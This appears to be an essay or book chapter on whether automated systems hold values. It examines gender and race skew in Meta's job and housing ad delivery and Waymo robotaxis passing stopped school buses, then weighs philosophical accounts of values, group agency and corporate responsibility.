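In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing adverts and announced a settlement the same day. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty. Meta also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System, which corrects the delivery of housing adverts while they run. The U.S. Department of Justice said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Meta chose to extend the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

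The system compares each group's share of the advert's showings with a target, which is the group's share of all adverts that Meta showed to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men get 40% of the showings and women 60%, and the target is 50% each, the variance is 10%. When the variance is too large, the system multiplies the advertiser's bids up or down for different users. It can do this without identifying whether rival bids or predicted relevance caused the difference.

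Imana and colleagues tested the system by running adverts in pairs and declaring one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on. They used adverts for things like golf and hair products, because advertisers must declare real housing adverts and so couldn't run them with the system off. Over 36 pairs, the system considerably reduced variance by race. Variance by gender was usually small already. Adverts with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and cost 12% more per person reached.

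The team didn't have Meta's targets, so they used the average delivery of the corrected adverts instead. This almost guarantees that corrected adverts look accurate, so the raw shares are better evidence. Without the system, 60% to 65% of one hair advert's showings went to Black users. The share fell to 43% or 44% when the team declared the advert as housing, but was still 55% to 60% when they declared it as employment or credit. This is a single advert, run three times in each category, and the comparison concerns race rather than gender. Still, it suggests that Meta's voluntary correction for job adverts was much weaker than the one the settlement required.

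Two European rights bodies have since ruled against Meta over job adverts. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm doesn't discriminate by gender, and that Facebook must revise it, KVIA reported. The campaign group Global Witness had run test adverts for mechanics, which went mostly to men, and for preschool teachers, which went mostly to women. In October 2025 France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, found indirect sex discrimination. Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

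Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch group that complained, described the hearing in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview from October 2026. Bannor said Meta acknowledged there that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees which advert. Meta also argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

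In the newest audit, *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was using Google search adverts to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but the adverts consistently went more to users whom Google had labelled male. The remedy was to split the budget between campaigns aimed at different gender labels. An ordinary split would have excluded people whose gender Google can't infer, because Google doesn't let advertisers target them, so Corpus and Koenecke designed one that included them. It reduced the skew and cost less than targeting everyone by gender.

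### Does the system rank men above women?

In these experiments, auditors change only the picture or the budget, so if the audience changes, they know the cause. They could not learn this just by watching which adverts appear on people's screens.

But if Facebook's system ranked men above women, the cashier adverts should have gone mostly to men too, and the advert in the budget test should not have switched from a male majority to a female one when the team spent more. To test the narrower claim that the system reserves good jobs for men, auditors would need adverts that differ in pay but not in how strongly people associate the work with men or women. The lumber and cashier adverts can't test this because they differ in too many ways.

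Meta's reported use of gender also doesn't settle whether the system prefers one gender. The liver models used age to predict survival without containing a preference for any age, and an advert system can use gender to predict clicks in the same way. The results fit much better with an as-if reading in which the system pursues cheap clicks and gives no weight to who misses out. This reading predicts that lumber adverts will go to men and cashier adverts to women, and that a bigger budget will bring in people who cost more to reach.

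### Correcting the outcome anyway

Regulators haven't needed to decide what the system values. The Dutch and French rulings concern indirect discrimination. Lambrecht and Tucker explain that in US employment law, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its "disparate impact" on a group, even without any intent to discriminate. They add that the law on targeted adverts was unsettled. Under its settlement, Meta changed how housing adverts reach people but continued to deny wrongdoing.

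The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. An advertiser can pay more to reach women if rival bids are the problem, but if the platform's predictions are wrong, its engineers can correct them and the advertiser shouldn't have to pay. Some remedies are also unavailable to advertisers. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run a separate campaign for each sex, Facebook rejected the adverts because its rules against job discrimination forbid excluding either sex.

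Someone also has to decide what a fair correction would be. In the invented auction, the employer could spend its $9 on 375 men and 375 women. That would reach 75 more women but 225 fewer men. Reaching 600 of each would cost $18, and either the employer or the platform would have to pay the extra $9.

Whether an advert reaches men and women equally also depends on what is counted. The settlement counts showings. Imana and colleagues point out that, by this measure, an advert is perfectly balanced if 100 men each see it once and one woman sees it 100 times. They would count people instead. An employer might care more about clicks, since only people who click can apply. By that count the STEM advert needed no correction, because men clicked on it 3,570 times and women 3,507 times.

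## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Outsiders can't run repeated, controlled tests of how a robotaxi behaves around a school bus, as auditors of job adverts could by changing one detail at a time. They learn about its behaviour mostly from incidents that somebody happened to film. In many such incidents since 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, have passed school buses that had stopped for children. This is illegal in every US state. The bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side.

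### From the first video to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the regulator's first investigation on 17 October, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the left side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

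Many more cases came from Austin, Texas. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. It told Community Impact that Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and refused (*Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025).

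By then Waymo had changed its software. It updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles for that update. The incidents continued, and the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another on 25 March, while children were boarding.

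On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete (Reuters, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). The query will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

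A query does not establish that the remedy failed. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately and has not announced a probable cause.

### A courtesy rule and a new prediction method

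Waymo explained the defect in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Its software has features that stop the car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, and these features had existed for some time without causing this problem. In a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the road.

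Each part could have seemed sensible to the people who built it. A car should move if a bus is trying to get past, and a new prediction method can be better on average but wrong about a bus that is standing still. Together, the two parts made the cars put clearing the road ahead of waiting for children. The courtesy rule was already in the software before August, but someone watching the cars then could have concluded that they always wait for school buses. That conclusion would have fitted the record up to that point and been wrong in the autumn.

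With the remedy, the software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo also mentioned other improvements around school buses, without describing them, and didn't mention correcting the predictions. If the remedy works as Waymo described, the car should wait even when the prediction is wrong, but only if the software detects the school bus and its active signals.

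Waymo linked 12 citations to this defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. That is fewer than the 19 incidents Austin alone had documented by late November. The others may have had different causes, or may not have led to a citation by the time Waymo counted.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best documented later incident happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo completed the remedy. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs it from video. The Waymo car, travelling in the opposite direction to the bus, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car's software sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".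 The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

The car seems to have lacked a fact and been given the wrong one, rather than to have put progress first, since it stopped when others didn't and then asked a factual question. Still, the agent's answer can't be the whole explanation. Either the software hadn't recognised the stop arms, which would be a perception fault, or it had and the agent's answer overrode them. The second would be a design choice to rely on the agent over the software's own detection, a little like Uber's reliance on its operator in Tempe. The NTSB hasn't determined which of these happened.

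### Which causes the investigations support

Some evidence suggests that the cars had trouble recognising the buses or their signals. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that the bus in Atlanta partly blocked a driveway, which kept the car from detecting the bus's signals. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing the company was working with the Austin district to collect data on lighting patterns. Waymo would have little need for this data if the courtesy rule had been the only problem.

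Prediction also matters, but the recall concerns cars that wrongly predicted they were blocking another vehicle. Nobody has published evidence that a Waymo passed a bus because it misjudged where a child would go. In the recall filing, Waymo wrote that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing, and that no collisions had resulted. NHTSA could check this with the material it requested in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which includes video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users.

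The planner's courtesy rule is the explanation with the most direct evidence, but that evidence comes from Waymo itself and covers only the autumn of 2025. There is strong evidence of bad remote advice only for the January incident. So the robotaxis probably passed stopped school buses for several reasons.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suspects a broader change. She told The Verge that the incidents resemble the problems that follow a shift in architecture from separate modules towards end-to-end learning, in which one model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Waymo says it uses a mixture of the two. The new prediction method is consistent with Cummings's suspicion, but Waymo could have adopted it without changing anything else.

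Xiaomi's car division describes one such mixture in *DriveFoundry* (2026). A learned model proposes several manoeuvres, a separate rule-based check removes those that break hard constraints, and the system picks the remaining one with the highest score. The score combines rules with learned estimates. *DriveFoundry* distinguishes two ways the system can miss the best permitted manoeuvre. The model may never propose it, or the system may give another a higher score. With a school bus, the check could also fail to forbid passing because no earlier component reported a stop arm. Any of these three errors can send a car past a stop arm, and a bus camera would record the same thing each time.

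### Twenty violations out of how many?

Austin's school buses have cameras that flag possible violations. A contractor's staff filter the footage, and school police decide whether to cite the vehicle's owner (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). This system keeps a good record of cars that passed but doesn't count the Waymos that stopped. The cameras may also explain why so many known cases come from Austin. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, but a district without such cameras could miss them.

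Suppose the record contains 20 violations. What they show depends on how often the cars met a stopped school bus.

| | 200 encounters | 20,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Range consistent with the data (95% confidence) | About 6% to 15% | About 0.06% to 0.15% |
| Chance of at least one violation in the next ten encounters | 65% | 1% |

If there were 200 encounters, the cars often fail to stop, and a tester would probably see a failure within a day. If there were 20,000, they nearly always stop, and the claim that they generally put progress ahead of the law is wrong. The lower rate could still be unacceptable, because a fleet that met a thousand stopped buses a day would commit about one violation daily.

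A low overall violation rate can also hide a consistent failure in one kind of encounter. If 25 of the 20,000 encounters began in a driveway beside the bus, and all 20 violations happened in those 25, the cars would fail 80% of the time there. An analyst therefore needs to know how many encounters of each kind there were. Miles driven are a poor substitute because a car can drive many miles without meeting a school bus.

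NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Bot Mutiny reports that the answer is not public and that even the total number of incidents in the recall query is confidential. In a separate investigation, into a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA asked how often each vehicle had driven through a school zone. The answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

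Comparisons with human drivers need the same figures. Waymo told Community Impact in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than people at stopping for school buses. School Bus Fleet reported that the Austin district has recorded thousands of violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But people also drive the vast majority of cars, so the totals don't show whether a person or a Waymo is more likely to pass a given stopped bus.

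### When incidents continue after a repair

Most of the incidents came after the remedy, but this comparison also needs a denominator. The defective release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 24 in the next 36 school weeks. Most would have come after the remedy, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by 70%, from 2.2 to 0.67. If the fleet also grew, the rate per encounter would have fallen further. The later incidents show that the remedy didn't solve the whole problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent.

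Waymo's statement about citations has the same weakness. After n encounters without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 1.5% after 200 encounters and 0.015% after 20,000. The months since March include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it and the police decide to issue one.

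Even an exact count of encounters might not show what the remedy fixed. Suppose the old software passed stopped school buses 50 times in every 10,000 encounters: 30 times because of the courtesy rule, 15 because it missed the signals, and 5 because remote staff gave wrong answers.

| Cause | Before | Courtesy rule fully repaired | Every cause reduced by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy rule | 30 | 0 | 12 |
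| Missed signals | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong remote answers | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Either repair would leave 20 violations. If Waymo has fully repaired the courtesy rule, more work on that rule won't prevent any of them. If it has only weakened every cause, the rule still sometimes sends cars past stopped school buses. Waymo could use its logs to tell which of these happened.

A persistent pattern is therefore weak evidence of a stable priority. It could also come from a perception fault, or from Waymo fixing the planner when the remaining problem was in another part of the system. The January incident fits the last explanation fairly well, because a rule about waiting for active signals can't help once the software treats the bus as having no active signals.

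Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon, writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo seems to care more about expanding than about children's safety. The refusal to pause is better evidence for this than any car's behaviour, because people at Waymo knew they could pause and chose not to. But they also disputed the district's estimate of the risk. As with the language models that diagnosed patients, they could have made the same choice because they thought the danger was low or because they gave it little weight.

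### Test encounters that could separate the causes

Waymo or a regulator could stage pairs of encounters on a closed road, with a real bus and child-sized dummies. The two encounters in each pair would differ in only one detail.

| What differs | Result to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The signals are in full view or partly hidden | Passes only when they are hidden | A recognition fault |
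| The car is clear of the bus's path or blocking it | Passes only when it is blocking the bus | The courtesy rule is still active |
| The remote agent answers correctly or wrongly | Passes only after a wrong answer | Remote advice can override the sensors |
| A dummy child stands still or moves towards the road | Passes only when the child stands still | The car relies on predicting children instead of obeying the signals |
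| The bus waits for 20 seconds or three minutes | Passes only during the long wait | Delay can outweigh the duty to wait |

The waiting-time test comes closest to testing a value. We would need logs showing that the software recognised the signals throughout and didn't calculate that it was blocking anyone, and that remote staff gave no advice. If the car still passed the bus after long waits, and did the same with other buses on other streets, we could reasonably say that it ranks progress above waiting once the delay is long enough. Running every pair on the software from before and after the remedy would also show which failures Waymo had removed.

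Ordinary encounters would be an inefficient test. If the software committed a violation in 0.1% of encounters, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none in a hundred. It would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that the rate was below 0.1%. Testers would learn more from recreating the conditions of known incidents, or from replaying the recorded sensor data through both versions of the software.

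## Whether the values belong to the designers, the system or the observer

Suppose the staged encounters showed that a Waymo always drives past a stopped school bus after waiting three minutes, and suppose nobody at the company intended this. Some philosophers would deny that the car values progress over waiting, because nobody designed it to. Others would say the description is true if it keeps predicting what the car does, whatever the designers intended. More test drives wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides accept the same facts about the car's behavior. But each view has consequences for the cases, and some of those consequences are easier to accept than others.

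### Values that designers put in

In 2020 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argued that a technology embodies a value if people designed it for that value and, because of that design, using it properly promotes the value. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to prevent floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, although its designers had well-being in mind.

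Van de Poel wants to attribute to a system only what comes from the system itself. The designers' intentions aren't enough, as the pacemaker example shows. Results aren't enough either. A single crash wouldn't show that a self-driving car is unsafe, because misuse or freak circumstances could have caused it.

Large systems usually grow piece by piece, so van de Poel sets a looser condition for them to embody a value. Some components must be designed for the value, and the system must promote the value because of those components. In the example car, the planning team set a ratio of 99 to protect pedestrians, but the detector discards faint detections of pedestrians before the planner can react. The car embodies some protection for pedestrians, since it brakes for those it recognises, but much less than the planning team intended. The ratio of 1 is a side effect rather than an embodied value,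 because nobody designed the car for it.

This is a natural way to describe an accident of engineering. But van de Poel's conditions apply to one value at a time, and a tradeoff is an exchange rate between two values. The example car probably embodies both safety and comfort, but we can't infer from that how much of one it gives up for the other.

Van de Poel also considers a harder case, a recommender system that regularly traps people in filter bubbles although nobody wanted it to. Calling this only a side effect seems too lenient. Van de Poel argues that once a harm keeps recurring, the designers have an obligation to redesign the system. Until they do, the system fails to embody a positive value but doesn't embody a negative one. On this view, Facebook's advert system failed to embody fairness but never embodied a preference for men. Meta's correction for housing adverts was an attempt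 to add fairness. The correction for job adverts, which seemed much weaker in the one advert tested, may be more like the pacemaker.

The Uber crash exposes a weakness in Van de Poel's view, which judges a system by what happens when the people in it follow their instructions. By the NTSB's estimate, an attentive operator could have prevented the crash, so the test programme could count as embodying safety, even though Uber knew some operators broke its rule against using phones. Van de Poel accepts that people sometimes ignore a rule, and would say the value was embodied but not realised. That is too generous to a company with evidence that its rule wasn't working. A stricter version of the view would base the judgement on how operators could be expected to behave.

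### Values that stay with people

In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) reject the idea of embodied values. They define a value as something a person or group regards as important, and point out that people keep reinterpreting their values. For example, respect for persons came to require informed consent in medical experiments only in the 1970s. Code can't regard anything as important, so in their view "values remain in human beings".

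One of their examples is the STEM careers advert that reached more men than women. "Gender and gender bias were not in the code", they write. The skew came from the code combined with the shops' bids and the advertisers' wish to save money. People called the system biased because they cared about who learned of these careers.

They also use Israel's Iron Dome missile defence to challenge van de Poel. Suppose it stops every rocket, and so embodies the protection of Israeli lives. If Hamas then finds a tactic that gets through, they ask whether the system no longer embodies that value, although nobody has changed its code. Van de Poel could reply that a technology embodies a value only under suitable conditions, and that the new tactic changed the conditions. A dike doesn't stop being a safety device in an exceptional storm. But if the new tactic became normal, the system would no longer meet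 van de Poel's test, so whether it embodies the value depends partly on what its opponents do.

Johnson and Verdicchio think that an artefact's characteristics can give people reasons to attribute values to it. They don't mind engineers saying that a piece of code "defends lives", as long as this helps the team. They object to such talk in public because it suggests that recoding would solve the problem. That objection is fair for the advert auction, where the shops' bids are outside Facebook's code. However, Meta's correction for housing adverts considerably reduced differences in delivery by race without changing any rival's bid, so recoding can help even when part of the cause is outside the code.

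The example car's ratio of 1 is harder to attribute to particular people. Neither the planning team nor the detection team believed in it, and nobody asked the passengers. If only people can hold values, this tradeoff is nobody's value. That seems right, but the ratio still predicts when the car will brake, and we need some way to describe that. An as-if reading, in which the car acts as if it held this value, is enough. McFadden needed nothing stronger to describe a highway agency.

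### Values as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes it "usefully and voluminously predictable", and that there is no further question of whether it really has them. His usual example was a chess computer. We can predict its moves from the physics of its circuits, or from its program, assuming the program runs as designed. We can also assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will make the best move. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance.

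According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires only if we need the intentional stance to predict its behaviour reliably and in detail. He was replying to the objection that even a lectern would count as having desires, since we can predict that it will stay where it is by assuming it wants to. Physics predicts the lectern's behaviour at least as well, so we don't need to attribute desires to it.

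The same reply applies when we can predict a system's behavior better from its modules than from the values we attribute to it. We can predict when Uber's test car would brake hard from its emergency rules, but not from a ranking of a smooth ride above a life. Dennett's standard therefore doesn't justify attributing that ranking to the car.

The example car is a harder case. An outsider who has only its braking record can predict its braking well using a ratio of 1. An engineer who knows both cut-offs can predict it just as well on ordinary roads, and better if someone lowers the detector's cut-off. It seems odd for the car to have a value for the outsider but not for the engineer. The same objection applies to people. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* describes a Martian super-scientist who doesn't need beliefs and desires to predict what people do. If people have beliefs only because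 others need the intentional stance to predict them, it seems they would have none for the Martian.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of an animal that looks for food in many ways, prompted by different things it senses. No single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, so saying that the animal wants food picks out a pattern that a chemist would miss. On this account, whether an aim belongs to the system depends on whether it unites behaviour that no single mechanism unites, and not just on who is making the prediction.

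Uber's car fails this test, because one suppression rule explains the missing second of braking. The Waymo incidents probably fail it too. A courtesy rule, hidden signals and a wrong answer from a remote agent may all have sent cars past school buses, but these were probably separate faults that had the same result. An animal that can't reach food one way tries another, whereas there is no reason to think that Waymo's cars would start missing more signals to make up for a repaired courtesy rule.

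Language models are better candidates for Dennett's intentional stance, because no engineer can predict a diagnosis by reading billions of numerical weights. Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability carried most of the information in a model's other answers, which is the kind of evidence Dennett's view requires. This evidence supports attributing beliefs more than values, because the costs that Yamin and colleagues fitted to older models shifted when a probability appeared in the prompt.

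### Understanding the parts without understanding the whole

Someone can know how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, and how to write and train a neural network, yet have little idea what the trained network is doing. Understanding every part and connection doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. Similarly, checking that every part is safe doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe. An inspector who checked each logic gate in a computer would find nothing wrong with any of them, even if the computer was running a malicious program.

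Good intentions don't reliably combine into a good result either. The people in a large organisation may all care about safety, but nobody can follow everything the others do. The two teams that built the example car had the same problem on a small scale.

This argument is sometimes a reason to use the intentional stance, but it doesn't show that the whole has values of its own. Engineers build very complicated systems that they understand, mainly by keeping the connections between modules simple. The example car has only two cut-offs to compare, 0.5 and 0.01, so one person who looks at both can understand its behavior. A jointly trained driving system may have no such numbers, so a description of its aims could remain the best one available.

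### A group that disagrees with its members

Some philosophers argue that a whole can have attitudes of its own. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, starts with firms and states, whose behaviour social scientists can't explain without treating them as agents with goals. If our best explanations of something require it to have a property, we have a provisional reason to believe it does, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity.

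List holds that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. If we can successfully predict what something will do by taking the intentional stance, that is good evidence that it meets these conditions. But unlike Dennett, List doesn't think that being predictable in this way is what makes something an agent.

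A group's judgements can also differ from those of its members. Suppose three managers must decide whether a robotaxi may run without a safety driver. Company policy is to approve this if and only if the robotaxi's detector and emergency braking are both reliable.

| | Is the detector reliable? | Is the braking reliable? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
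| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but most of them accept each condition and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two together. This is called the discursive dilemma. The committee could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and drawing the conclusion from the results. It would then approve the robotaxi, although two of its three members oppose approval. If it voted only on approval, it would reject the robotaxi, but no majority would agree on a reason.

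With a third condition, the committee can approve the robotaxi even though all three managers oppose it. This happens when each manager thinks a different condition has failed, because every condition then passes by two votes to one.

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) explain that the dilemma illustrates a general theorem they had proved two years earlier. No voting procedure that satisfies certain minimal conditions can always produce consistent group judgements. The members' votes still determine what the group decides, but the group can't in general stay consistent if it settles each question just by counting its members' views on it. This is why List thinks that a group's attitudes don't reduce to those of its members.

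*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests this argument empirically and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the dilemma is about how to design institutions, not about whether groups have minds. The objection has some force, because the committee's approval comes entirely from three people's votes and a counting rule. But the argument that social scientists need to treat firms as agents doesn't rely on the dilemma, so the objection doesn't refute it.

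A chain of software modules can behave like the committee. Suppose one module estimates that an object is 60% likely to be a person, and another that a person there would be 60% likely to step into the road. Both figures are above 50%, so each module passes on only a "yes". The planner then brakes for a person stepping out, although the chance of that is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and no module estimated it to be more likely than not.

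### What the pipeline lacks

List says that group agents and AI systems function well only if they are rational as a whole and revise their beliefs when new information comes in. A committee that noticed it had accepted both conditions but rejected the conclusion could reopen the discussion. Uber's software couldn't do anything similar. It discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it relabelled her, so it couldn't detect that a supposedly stationary object kept moving. The car whose choices formed a loop also had no module that compared those choices.

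This isn't true of every pipeline, because engineers could add a module that checks for contradictions. The Waymo in Austin did part of this when its software sent a remote agent a question about the bus's signals, but the agent answered incorrectly and the car drove on.

Uber rewrote its emergency rules, and Waymo recalled its software. The companies could correct themselves because people at both could compare what the cars did with what they wanted the cars to do. List's account of group agents therefore fits Uber and Waymo much better than it fits their cars.

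A car might still meet the three basic conditions, with a list of objects as its beliefs, cost terms as its desires, and brakes to act with. The example car would then want to avoid hitting people as strongly as its planning team intended, but falsely believe that the road was empty. This is very different from saying that it considers a needless stop as bad as a death.

### Where the views part

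Applied to the example car, the views come out as follows.

| | Van de Poel | Johnson and Verdicchio | Dennett | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone have intended or held the value? | Yes, the designers | Yes, the people involved | No | No |
| Is successful prediction enough? | No | No | Yes, if we need the intentional stance to get it | No, but it is evidence |
| What is the ratio of 1? | A side effect | Nobody's value | At most a useful summary for an outsider | The result of a ratio of 99 and a false belief |

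The disagreement about intention arises partly because the word "value" is used for different purposes. Van de Poel wants to check whether designers have kept their promises, so it makes sense to ask what they designed the system to do. Dennett wants to explain and predict behaviour, and whether anyone intended the result makes no difference to a prediction.

The disagreement about prediction matters more in practice, because an engineer who took the ratio of 1 to be the example car's real priority would try to repair the wrong module. An attribution meant to guide repairs must therefore also predict what happens when someone changes a part. Dennett could accept this as a demand for better predictions, but meeting it usually requires looking inside the system, which List's conditions also require. Even looking inside may not show whether the detector's cut-off is a mistake or serves a company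 goal.

### Answering for a tradeoff nobody chose

Responsibility doesn't follow from any of these attributions. A dog wants food, but we don't hold it morally responsible for stealing a sausage. According to List, an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge right and wrong and act on those judgements, has or can reasonably get the information it needs, and controls its choice. Today's driving software doesn't clearly meet the first condition.

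A company can meet all three even when none of its employees does. In the example car, the detection engineers knew about the cut-off of 0.5 and the planning engineers about the ratio of 99, but nobody knew their combined effect. The company had access to both numbers, could have tested the whole car, and could have changed either setting. It could also have set up a safety committee to ask whether the result was acceptable. The company can therefore be responsible for the tradeoff even though nobody chose it and the car has no values.

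List uses the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* to illustrate the danger of looking only for guilty individuals. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap and argues that holding the company itself responsible could have closed it.

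Individuals can still be responsible for what a group or a machine does if they operated, authorised or designed it. At Uber, managers who cut each crew from two people to one, or who rarely checked the operators' videos, could be responsible for those decisions even if they didn't choose how the car would balance false alarms against real emergencies.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility. Otherwise, companies could escape blame by saying "the algorithm did it". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral machines is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only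 if holding the group responsible already has an independent justification, which the company's knowledge and control could provide.

The law can also impose strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for any harm their system does, even if they were careful. List compares this to rules in the food industry. It suits cases where the company couldn't reasonably have discovered how its modules would interact. An organization can pay compensation or repair a fault without deserving blame. For example, NHS Blood and Transplant removed the factor that lowered the scores of liver patients in hospital, and nobody had to show that it had wanted to disadvantage them.

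Deciding who should be held responsible is harder when the modules come from different organisations. Autoware's developers publish default cut-offs without knowing which vehicles will use them, and shops that bid to show adverts to women don't know which job adverts they displace. In both cases, the best candidate is whoever combines the parts and can test the result. For Autoware, that is the integrator who fits it to a vehicle, and for the adverts, it is Meta, which runs the auction.
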